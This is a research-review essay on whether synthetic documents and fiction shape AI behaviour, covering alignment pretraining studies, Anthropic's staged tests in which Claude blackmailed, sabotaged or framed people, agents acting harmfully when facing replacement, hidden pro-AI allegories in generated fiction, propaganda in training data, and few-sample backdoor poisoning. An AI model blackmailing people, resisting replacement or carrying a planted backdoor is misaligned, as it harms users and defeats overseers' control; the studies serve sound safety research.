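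The researchers then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments in which following the Charter and choosing the lowest price led to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the copy trained on Charter documents followed the Charter 90% of the time, and the copy trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both copies had received the same examples, so the earlier documents determined what each learned from them.

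The researchers repeated this with 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, changed to contradict the documents. The first copy followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. The altered examples had such a large effect because only they distinguish the two motives. Following the Charter is consistent with the other 8,028 examples, while hiring the cheapest crew is consistent with all 8,192. In smaller models too, and with up to a billion tokens of documents, the make-up of the examples mattered more than the amount of text that came before them.

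The first copy had largely stopped following the Charter, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the Charter about as much as before. Anyone who judged the documents by what the model said would have concluded that they still worked.

Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples that covered only five of the Charter's seven rules. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed an AI applying the two rules with documents that only described them. The successful documents in the study by Tice and colleagues all showed an AI making a particular decision. Even a well-argued essay in favor of a principle may therefore improve a model's conduct less than a document that shows an AI acting on it.

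The training method also mattered. In a Gemma 4 model, Charter documents raised Charter-following by 34 percentage points when the researchers fine-tuned on examples, but by only 8 when they used reinforcement learning without visible reasoning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the Charter and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. Most of these figures come from single runs in one invented world, and the researchers expect leading companies to have better methods.

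### Why the results differ

Both main studies found that the documents changed answers to questions like those they came from. OpenAI found no consistent effect on other kinds of conduct, but the original study didn't measure those, so the results don't conflict. Similarity between the test and the training text therefore explains more than any other difference. It also explains why the novels did so little, why the effect at OpenAI was weaker in chat than on similar questions and weaker still in work with tools, and why the Charter documents helped less with rules that the later examples left out.

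Reinforcement learning probably accounts for some of the remainder. The Gemma 4 comparison is the cleanest evidence, because it used the same documents and changed only the later training method. At OpenAI, most of the chat scores rose during reinforcement learning regardless of which documents the copy was trained on, and this rise was larger than any difference between good-AI and bad-AI text. But the difference on the original questions remained after the same training, so training on reasoning doesn't simply erase the effect of the documents.

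Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), training on about 2,700 generated documents raised a model's score on a test of compassion for animals to 77%, while training on question-and-answer pairs with similar content raised it only to 40%. After further fine-tuning on unrelated conversations, the scores were 48% and 42%, so the documents' advantage shrank from 37 percentage points to 6.

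The stage at which the documents were added is a weaker explanation. OpenAI added them after pretraining, but Tice and colleagues had found that late documents worked well in their own models. When they presented their results online, a commenter asked them to try ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents, to see whether the place in pretraining mattered. Tice and colleagues said they were keen to study this. Their version with documents only in the final stage partly answers the question, since its 15% after post-training was close to the 13% for the version with documents throughout.

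Model size alone explains little about these results. The Charter documents worked in a model with 110 billion parameters as long as no example contradicted them, and the quarantine documents worked at 120 billion but not reliably at 30 or 550 billion. In the older Anthropic study, documents about cheating increased reasoning about reward more in larger models than in smaller ones. OpenAI's model differed from the original ones in size, post-training and quantity of documents, so comparing these two studies can't isolate the effect of size.

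Geodesic Research, the group behind the original study, now describes alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" under the post-training that companies use, and has moved from training models from scratch to midtraining larger open ones. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3 Flash on generated documents and then on sample conversations. They credit the conversations with instilling the traits robustly, even in unfamiliar situations, which hints that the main influence comes from the conversations.

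### The missing human text

Tice et al. and OpenAI both compared mass-produced text about good AIs with mass-produced text about bad ones, or with no added text. Their results rule out the claim that models learn nothing from such text. But neither compared it with human writing, so a model might still learn more from a careful essay than from a generated article of the same length.

The models in the original study may also have been too weak to recognise mass-produced text. In *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum discussion from June 2026, a commenter worries that more capable models will recognise and discount documents made to shape them. The method might then work well in moderately capable models and fail in later ones in ways that are hard to notice. The commenter admits that the evidence is weak, and a reply cites the finding by Slocum and colleagues that signs of authority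 made little difference to what a model believed. OpenAI's results don't fit the worry especially well either, because a model that had dismissed the documents as fabricated should have ignored them on the original questions too, but there they still had an effect.

Directly comparing effortful writing with mass-produced text would be hard at full scale. The 500 million tokens that worked late in training equal 12,500 essays of 30,000 words, too many to commission if each took a year to write. In a smaller experiment, researchers could take a few hundred existing human essays and stories about AI, have a cheap model rewrite each with the same claims, events and length, and train one copy of a model on the originals and another on the rewrites. The tests would have to cover behavior as well as opinions, and use situations that appear in neither set.

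## Whether careful writing does more than bulk

No one has yet run such an experiment. The closest evidence comes from teams that have compared different kinds of machine-written text, sometimes holding the amount constant, to learn what makes training text more effective per token. Anthropic ran the most detailed comparisons while trying to stop Claude from resorting to blackmail in staged tests.

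### Right answers and good reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It took the unethical action 22% of the time on average. They first tried training it on situations much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could achieve a strongly held goal by unethical means, and the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to do so. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

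The researchers then added instructions to Claude's prompt while it generated the transcripts, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly within established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI in the new transcripts still declined, but it also discussed why. In one, an AI could alter performance data that will be used to compare it unfairly with other systems. It notes that altering the data would be falsification, agrees that the comparison is flawed, and decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. Training on the best set of these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%. The number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers cut the datasets to 8,000 each.

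In the most efficient training text, which was less like the test, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The AI declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests looking for delays in the approval process.

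| Training text | Amount | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI declines | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

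In the experiments by Tice and colleagues and at OpenAI, text about AI helped most when it resembled the test. The advice was an exception. Its benefits extended further, and the model trained on it also did best overall on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

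Kutasov and colleagues tested what made the advice effective by leaving out one step of its production at a time. In the full process, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When Claude didn't revise the question, the misconduct rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When it didn't rewrite the answer, the rate was 19%, so the advice had very little effect without the rewrite.

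This is a large effect of careful revision, but the reviser was a language model. Each rewrite took one more request to Claude and also changed the text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra work from the effect of the better text. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could combine the drafting and rewriting steps. There is no reason to think a single draft as good as the revision would work less well. People did work on the procedure, trying many versions of the datasets, but their effort was spread over thousands of transcripts.

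Sincerity doesn't explain the results either. The reasoned transcripts were generated using instructions that were then left out of the training data. Readers would feel deceived if a columnist followed a sponsor's instructions and hid them, yet these transcripts worked much better than those generated without such instructions.

### A constitution and its commentaries

Claude's constitution is the closest thing in these experiments to the essay that took a year. It is a long document that people at Anthropic wrote with care to describe the character they want Claude to have. But Claude wrote most of the text used in this training, producing many documents based on the constitution.

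Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It divided these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress, and wrote several documents for each. A new instance of Claude then compared every document with the constitution and rewrote it where necessary, and a final step discarded the ones that still didn't fit. The full collection, including some fiction, came to more than 300 million tokens, as much text as 7,500 essays of 30,000 words each.

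The instructions for this library required Claude to leave out dates and authors' names and never to cite people with credentials, because any such details would be invented and could contradict what the model had already learned. These rules removed most of the clues a reader might use to judge an author. The instructions also required a range of opinions, including some documents that criticised the constitution.

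Training on this collection reduced the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%, and the rate kept falling as the researchers added text, up to 350 million tokens. A version that emphasized positive stories more reduced it from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents cut blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. A narrator explained how the AI character set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm. Kutasov and colleagues suspect this attention to the character's psychology matters, but concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

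Quantity therefore still helped when the text was good, but it wasn't enough by itself. OpenAI used a similar amount, 340 million tokens, and found no consistent benefit except on questions like those the documents were based on. OpenAI's documents showed AIs making particular choices, while Anthropic's discussed a whole character and the reasons for it. This may explain the different results, but the later training also differed. Anthropic's included some examples of harmless conduct, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training.

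It is also unclear how much the constitution's human authors contributed. To test this, researchers could have a chatbot draft a rival constitution in a minute, generate an equally large library from it, and compare models trained on each library. They could also train a model on the constitution alone, repeated many times. Kutasov and colleagues report neither test. Their results do suggest that a short, careful document can have a large influence by serving as the standard for correcting a great deal of other text. Any mistake in the document would then spread through the library too.

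The library's format also mattered, since models learned the constitution less well when Claude converted documents into questions and answers with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas unfamiliar facts in an assistant's answers might teach a model that the assistant makes things up. But a model can learn what the constitution contains without adopting it. Even after this training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

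### Rules with and without explanations

Developers call this kind of document a model specification, or model spec. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested what a spec should contain. They trained models on synthetic documents about a spec, then on sample conversations that followed it.

In a simple demonstration, the sample conversations included preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One specification attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another to a liking for American things. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different specification, and trained both on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. As with the trading clerks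 and their Charter, the documents determined what the copies learned from identical examples.

The researchers then used a more serious specification, which explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They tested two Qwen models as email agents that found out they might be replaced. Training on both the documents and the conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training only on conversations that included the AI's reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively, although on Qwen3 this method caught up when the researchers used many more conversations.

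The researchers also compared three specifications based on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the one with explanations. All three used the same amount of training text. Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

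This comparison is better evidence about effect per token than the one between Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, because the amount of text and the later training were similar. It favours text that gives reasons, as good essays usually do. But a language model could add reasons to a list of rules in seconds, so the result doesn't favour essays over generated text with the same content.

Documents help less with behaviour that later training examples leave out. Baines and colleagues invented "Python 4", a version of the programming language with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons and allowing a third truth value called Perhaps. They trained models on synthetic documents about eight rules, then on programs that used only four of them. The models became better at using those four but worse at using the others, which surprised the researchers. This may be because nothing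 connects two semicolons with a third truth value, so learning to apply one rule does little to make a model apply the other. The reasons in a specification may provide such a connection, as they did with the cheeses.

Baines and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Desiree Cho and others on training models with constitution documents. The study found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when models had to resist active pressure or when later training conflicted with the documents.

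### Faults that appear only in bulk

The Google DeepMind team that trained Gemini 3 Flash on positive traits also advises developers on a budget to save their best model for criticising and rewriting drafts. The team thinks a model can produce a better answer by rewriting a bad one than in a single attempt. This is a judgement from experience, since the team didn't test what happened without revision.

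A team training Gemini found a problem that careful editing of individual texts can't solve. To teach Gemini to take initiative appropriately, the team generated conversations in which the AI asked a user to clarify a vague request. Each conversation was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification constantly, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". In another collection, characters kept criticising something Gemini had done and then suddenly realising that it had been right. The team suspects that this gave the model a confused message.

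To find patterns across transcripts, the team had a language model read them in batches and list what they had in common. More than a fifth of the answers in one set began by validating the user's feelings. The team removed those answers and trained again. The new model opened this way 20% of the time instead of 26%, but was no better or worse at refusing to confirm a user's delusions. The model had picked up a habit from its training text that a test of its conduct didn't reveal.

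Human essays would probably share fewer of these habits if their authors worked separately. This advantage would come from having many authors, however long each one spent. A thousand people who each wrote a quick page might provide more variety than one careful writer who wrote a thousand pages. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents helped models apply a planted claim, but they varied a generator's prompts rather than the number of human writers.

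### Forty thousand stories about angels

Silverbook put more thought into his second collection of stories than into his first. He explains in *Silicon Morality Plays* that he borrowed the plots of the first collection's 5,000 novels because models were bad at ending stories at the right point. Readers had also sent in about 200 suggestions, but most didn't give the model enough structure. The second collection, described in *Special Persona Training*, has 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each about the benevolent being with an invented name. He hoped the name would avoid the bad reputation of AIs in fiction.

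The stories are set in periods from Song Dynasty China to the Great Depression, and take forms such as folk tales, journals and novels told through letters. The being may be an adviser, a village elder or an ordinary member of a household. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution, and the prompts included writing advice from Silverbook and his colleagues. Some principles were awkward to dramatise. Stories about preventing human extinction, for example, tended to include a villain like "Doctor Apocalypse".

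Geodesic Research, which ran Tice and colleagues' tests, called the stories beautiful, but 346 million tokens of them had less effect than the short documents about an AI's choices. Geodesic guessed that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions per token of how the being should behave. If so, they contained about as many as 17 million tokens of the short documents. That alone could explain their weaker effect, even if the model didn't discount them for being fiction.

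Silverbook has become somewhat more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a character. He suspects the stories are far too repetitive for people to enjoy but not nearly repetitive enough for training. He compares models to babies, who like very simple plots, and proposes trying the equivalent of *CocoMelon*, a cartoon for toddlers, next.

Anthropic's results suggest that he may be giving up on fiction too soon. Kutasov and colleagues significantly reduced misconduct by training on only 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow the constitution. They used a much more capable model and different tests, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, small amounts of fiction can be effective, perhaps when the model can connect the character's reasons to its own situation. If the effect depends on density, the best training stories might keep returning to the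 AI's decisions, even if a human editor would cut many of them.

### The Unslop contest

The Hyperstition AI Unslop Contest, held in 2026, was for fiction written by AI. "Slop" is a common name for worthless generated text. The *‘fiction by AI’ tag* page on Gwern's website credits the contest to Silverbook and Gwern, and Gwern has argued that prompting, searching and selecting can give AI output real value. Entrants had to generate the whole story with one prompt and couldn't edit the result, so they could put effort only into the prompt and the choice of what to submit. The *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* lists finalists including "The Tallyman", "The June" and "A Short Week".

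*The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* describes the winning entries, on a partial reading, as not slop but not especially good either. ChatGPT rated them very highly. Models asked to judge quality may therefore choose different stories than people would, and neither choice shows which stories would be better for training.

In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the forum user networked quotes Gwern's claim that many of the stories are hidden allegories about chatbots. Gwern hadn't asked for these allegories, and they struck him more than anything else. In his reading, they typically present AIs as powerless and suggest that people should give them more freedom. He calls this "AI allegory steganography", after the practice of hiding one message inside another, and says that most judges didn't notice it while reading the semifinalists.

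His main example, "The Tallyman", is about a supernatural debt collector that can only take exactly what it is owed. One reader couldn't find the allegory and suggested that Gwern had read it into the story. The reader wrote that Senator McCarthy would have found communism in half of the same stories. Another reader agreed that the Tallyman resembled an AI but saw no suggestion that its rules were wrong.

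A reply evidently by Gwern points to details in the text. The Tallyman has the voice of a clerk who has offered help ten thousand times, and a character beats it by arguing from its own rules, much as users try to talk chatbots out of theirs. It also shows "something near regret" at having to collect, which is unusual for a monster in this kind of horror. Gwern takes the regret as an argument for letting such a being use its own judgement. He concedes he could have chosen an easier example.

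The reply's case for the resemblance is good, but its case for the political message is weaker. Folk tales had creatures bound by their own bargains long before chatbots, and a writer can make a monster sad without proposing a change in its rules. A fair test would mix generated stories with human ones in the same genres and ask readers who don't know about the theory to describe the stories' themes. If the allegories turned up mainly in the generated stories, Gwern would have a much stronger case.

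The answer matters to anyone who trains models on generated fiction. A developer might request 40,000 stories about obedient AIs and receive many that subtly portray disobedience with sympathy. Each story could look harmless on its own. The Google DeepMind team's method of reading many texts together could help find such a theme, but only if the model used to read them could detect it.

### What made Claude blackmail people

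Kutasov and colleagues think Claude behaved badly in the staged tests partly because it had learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs. In their view, it took the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. They considered three possible causes and favour the third: that Anthropic's training in good conduct had accidentally rewarded blackmail, that other training such as programming had encouraged it, or that neither kind of training had covered this situation and Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

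Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. This result fits the idea that the model falls back on a general picture of AIs when it stops acting as its trained character, but it doesn't show where that picture came from.

The researchers' main evidence is that adding fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the later training stayed the same. Critics think the contrived scenario or stories of human blackmail could explain the misconduct equally well. They pointed out that the most efficient way to reduce it was ethical advice rather than stories about AIs.

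A defender of the research replied that the stories still show that expectations from pretraining can affect a model's behavior even after ordinary post-training, which makes Anthropic's explanation plausible. But the defender agreed that the research doesn't prove stories about evil AIs were the cause, and thought the contrived scenario probably had a large effect too.

The experiment with stories also lacked a useful control, such as a model trained on an equal amount of fiction about kind humans or wicked AIs. The comparison model simply skipped this stage of training. OpenAI did include documents about badly behaved AIs, and the model trained on them did at least as well on its blackmail test as the one trained on neither set. If such text were the main cause of blackmail, adding so much of it should have made the model do worse. OpenAI's model and later training were different, so this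 result doesn't refute the explanation for Claude, but it is evidence against a simple version of it.

Kutasov and colleagues also didn't rule out reinforcement learning on other tasks as a cause of the blackmail. They report that Claude's conduct improved during reinforcement learning, but the experiment used only tasks designed to make it less harmful. This is fair evidence that training in good conduct didn't cause the blackmail, but much weaker evidence about training on programming or other difficult tasks, which some critics suspect of encouraging a drive for power.

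A better test would remove fiction about villainous AIs from one model's pretraining data and an equal amount of fiction about human blackmailers from another's, then give both models the same post-training and the same staged dilemmas. Tice and colleagues came closest to this when they removed nearly all text about AI, but most of that model's advantage over the baseline disappeared after post-training. The model was also too weak to be tested in a scenario where it could blackmail someone.

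## What happens to cheap text outside the laboratory

The researchers in these experiments put their documents straight into the training data. When someone publishes stories on the web, a crawler first has to find them, and a developer's software then drops, keeps or repeats them before any model trains on them. Cheap text could therefore have little influence even if models never learned to give it less weight.

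### From a web page to a training set

Ettinger and colleagues took most of Olmo 3's pretraining text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and closely followed the process in *DataComp-LM* (2024). First, a program extracts the text from each page's code. In *DataComp-LM*, models trained on text from either of two other extraction programs scored at least 2.5 points higher on benchmarks than models trained on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies.

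Next, software removes duplicates. It finds exact copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from the text of each page, since identical pages get identical codes. Other methods find near copies by comparing samples of the pages' word sequences. This reduces a thousand copies of one story about a kind AI to a single copy. But the software compares wording, not meaning, so it keeps all the stories that give the same message in different words.

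Developers then score the remaining pages for quality and decide how often to use each one. Ettinger and colleagues wanted little repetition overall, with most of it in high-quality documents. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, gives exact figures. The model's developers counted the copies of each page and gave pages with more copies a higher weight. The table combines the two collections of English web pages in their data.

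| Copies of the page | Weight | Share of all pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20.0% |
| 2 to 5 | 3 | 18.7% |
| 6 to 100 | 5 | 18.4% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 | 0.3% |
| Over 1,000 | 10 | Under 0.01% |

Pages with more than one copy thus supply about 65% of the model's English web text. People tend to copy pages they value, so the developers give copied pages more weight, although they call copying only an indirect sign of quality. If many site owners independently copy an essay, that is some evidence of its quality, but one person can also put the same page on 1,001 websites. The system discounts such copies much more than it discounts mass-produced pages with different wording. Under these weights, the copied page counts ten times, whereas 1,001 differently worded pages would count 1,001 times in total.

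### What a quality score measures

A quality classifier is usually a small program that compares each page with examples of text the developers want. The one in *DataComp-LM* scores pages by their words and short phrases. Its examples of good text came from popular answers on a forum for simple explanations and from a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The developers kept the top-scoring tenth of the pages.

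Such a program can't measure how long an author worked or whether she meant what she wrote. It gives high scores to text that resembles clear, explanatory prose, which chatbots produce in seconds. Machine-written articles should therefore score well, while a difficult essay full of digressions or a poem in the kind of strict metre that Gwern recommends might score badly. The scores for cover letters on Freelancer.com had the same weakness once the site offered an AI tool.

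Developers can also judge a page by its source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a model's developers filtered out Russian state propaganda. They point to Latvia's media regulator, which has identified and restricted domains linked to Russian state-controlled media. They also filtered Russian-language pages by topic. They argue that Russian law suppresses one side on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the number of pages expressing the other view doesn't show how many people hold it. A thousand texts from one generator pose the same problem, though their agreement comes from the generator rather than the law.

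When developers favour reputable sources, propagandists have a reason to get their claims into those sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited websites from a pro-Kremlin network. Developers value Wikipedia highly as training text, so a claim that would carry little weight on its original site could carry more if it appeared on Wikipedia.

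Careful text can also disappear from the data when its owners withdraw it. FineWeb is an open collection of filtered web pages with more than 15 trillion tokens of English text, and a companion collection covers other languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles in FineWeb from state media, defined broadly enough to include the BBC. FineWeb's developers had removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, and doing both would have left 58 million articles.

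Among the English articles, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures depend on how one classifies outlets such as Voice of America. With labels from 2022, the share rose from 33% to 82%. The last sharp rise began in late 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold because publishers were blocking crawlers. Independent reporting is expensive, and publishers who want payment for it have reason to keep crawlers out, while governments usually want their articles to be free. A writer who wants models to learn from her essay also has to leave it open to crawlers.

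State media made up 0.2 to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. All of this state media had passed the filters.

### The Pravda network

Governments have published propaganda in bulk for years, and researchers can check whether chatbots repeat it, which makes it a natural experiment. The best-known case is Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that Pravda published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence AI models rather than human readers.

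NewsGuard put 15 of the network's false claims to ten chatbots, wording each claim as an innocent question, a leading question and a malicious request. According to the AI Incident Database, 33.55% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They tested 13 prompts on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support the claim.

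They criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure prompts and not publishing all of them. They also say it counted some answers as repeating a claim when those answers had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunking, so the second dispute is about how it sorted the answers, and nobody can settle that without seeing its rules.

Nearly all the Pravda citations came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, rather than to successful manipulation of the models. But the two explanations overlap, because a propagandist can invent an event that no newspaper will report and then publish the only pages about it. Thirteen prompts are too few to give a precise rate.

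A much larger study supports the low figures. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. Five leading models gave nearly 90,000 answers. Even on questions about propaganda themes, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

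The rate was far higher when researchers deliberately looked for data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had hardly covered. One claim, which GDI says is false, was that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed it to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

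| Audit | Questions | Answers | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, some on widely debunked claims | 416 | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% on propaganda themes |
| GDI | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70%, many with caveats |

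The audits tested different models and counted different things, but the choice of questions probably explains much of why their results differ. A few articles can dominate models' answers on a subject nobody else has written about, but even a large number has little effect when many other people have covered the subject.

Data voids don't explain every citation of state media, though. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, against 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These citations were most common on well-documented subjects. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated.

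The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. This fits the idea that cheap text gets less attention, but search engines may also rank well-known sites higher, and models favour text in a prompt when it is attributed to certain publishers. A preference for established outlets also doesn't protect against governments that run such outlets themselves.

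### Found by a search or learned in training

A chatbot may repeat a Pravda story because its search tool found the story and put it in the prompt, or because the story was in the training data and changed the model's weights. If the story came from search, its influence ends when the search engine stops returning the page. If the model learned the claim in training, it can repeat it without a source in the prompt, even after the page is removed from the web.

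Most evidence from the audits suggests that the assistants found the claims through search. A link in an answer shows that the assistant found the page, though the model may also have learned the claim in training. Dates can be more conclusive. Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of Volnoye in July 2026, and Mistral was repeating the claim in August, too soon for it to have passed through crawling, filtering and months of training. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources, since citations of hostile sources didn't increase before the election.

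Blocking the pages is a more direct test. GDI gave Claude's search tool a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for one with it. But about as many answers agreed with the claim (10 of 34 without the list and 13 with it). Other pages may have repeated the same claims, or the model may have drawn on its training, and the sample is too small to tell.

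Li and colleagues tested a controlled version of retrieval, in which researchers choose the pages. They asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, sometimes adding state media articles to the prompt. These articles moved answers towards the publishing country's claims. Adding state media articles also lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2, whereas adding Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so the change came entirely from the prompt.

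A publisher who relies on search therefore needs only a few pages on the right subject. This could work for someone who wants chatbots to describe a particular argument about AI safety when users ask about it. It does much less for someone who wants to shape a model's character, because the stories will never come up in most conversations and agent tasks.

### Chinese state media in the weights

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied influence through training by searching the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for text that the Chinese government had written or selected. They compared its pages with about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They counted a page as a match if it shared many five-word sequences with one of the articles.

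More than 3.1 million pages matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. CulturaX's developers had already removed duplicates, but the same passages remained on pages that otherwise differed. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have missed most of the text.

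The researchers then checked whether commercial models had probably trained on such text. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases and compared its continuation with the original. Models closely reproduced 3% to almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

Finally, they tested how scripted news affects a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar topics, dates and lengths, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. The copies had no search tool, so any difference between their answers had to come from training. Comparing the three separates the effect of government scripts from the effect of Chinese text in general.

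All three copies became more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer to a question in Chinese was more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 articles it answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer characters with it.

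This is good evidence that a model can absorb a message from text whose authors had an obvious motive to mislead. The effect may be smaller in commercial models, because Llama was trained on the articles just before its post-training, and later text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models by asking GPT-3.5 identical questions in Chinese and English. Human judges, reading both answers in the same language, picked the one from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. A similar comparison across 37 countries found that, where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the local language.

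These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Llama experiment, since Chinese speakers may also write more favourably about China without a government script. But together, the studies are strong evidence that bulk text can influence commercial models. The researchers expect the influence to be greatest when an institution produces a lot of text with consistent wording, in a language that is little used elsewhere and scarce in training data. English stories about kind AIs meet neither language condition. English makes up the largest part of the training data, and AI is already one of the subjects most written about in it.

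### A few documents and a rare phrase

A small number of pages can apparently be enough to influence a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its prompt. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to implant a backdoor stayed nearly the same rather than growing in proportion to the dataset, even though the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest.

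Part of the explanation is that when a trigger occurs in only *n* documents, those documents are all the evidence the model has about what follows it, whether there are a million other documents or a billion. Nothing in ordinary text contradicts them, and post-training is unlikely to include the trigger by accident.

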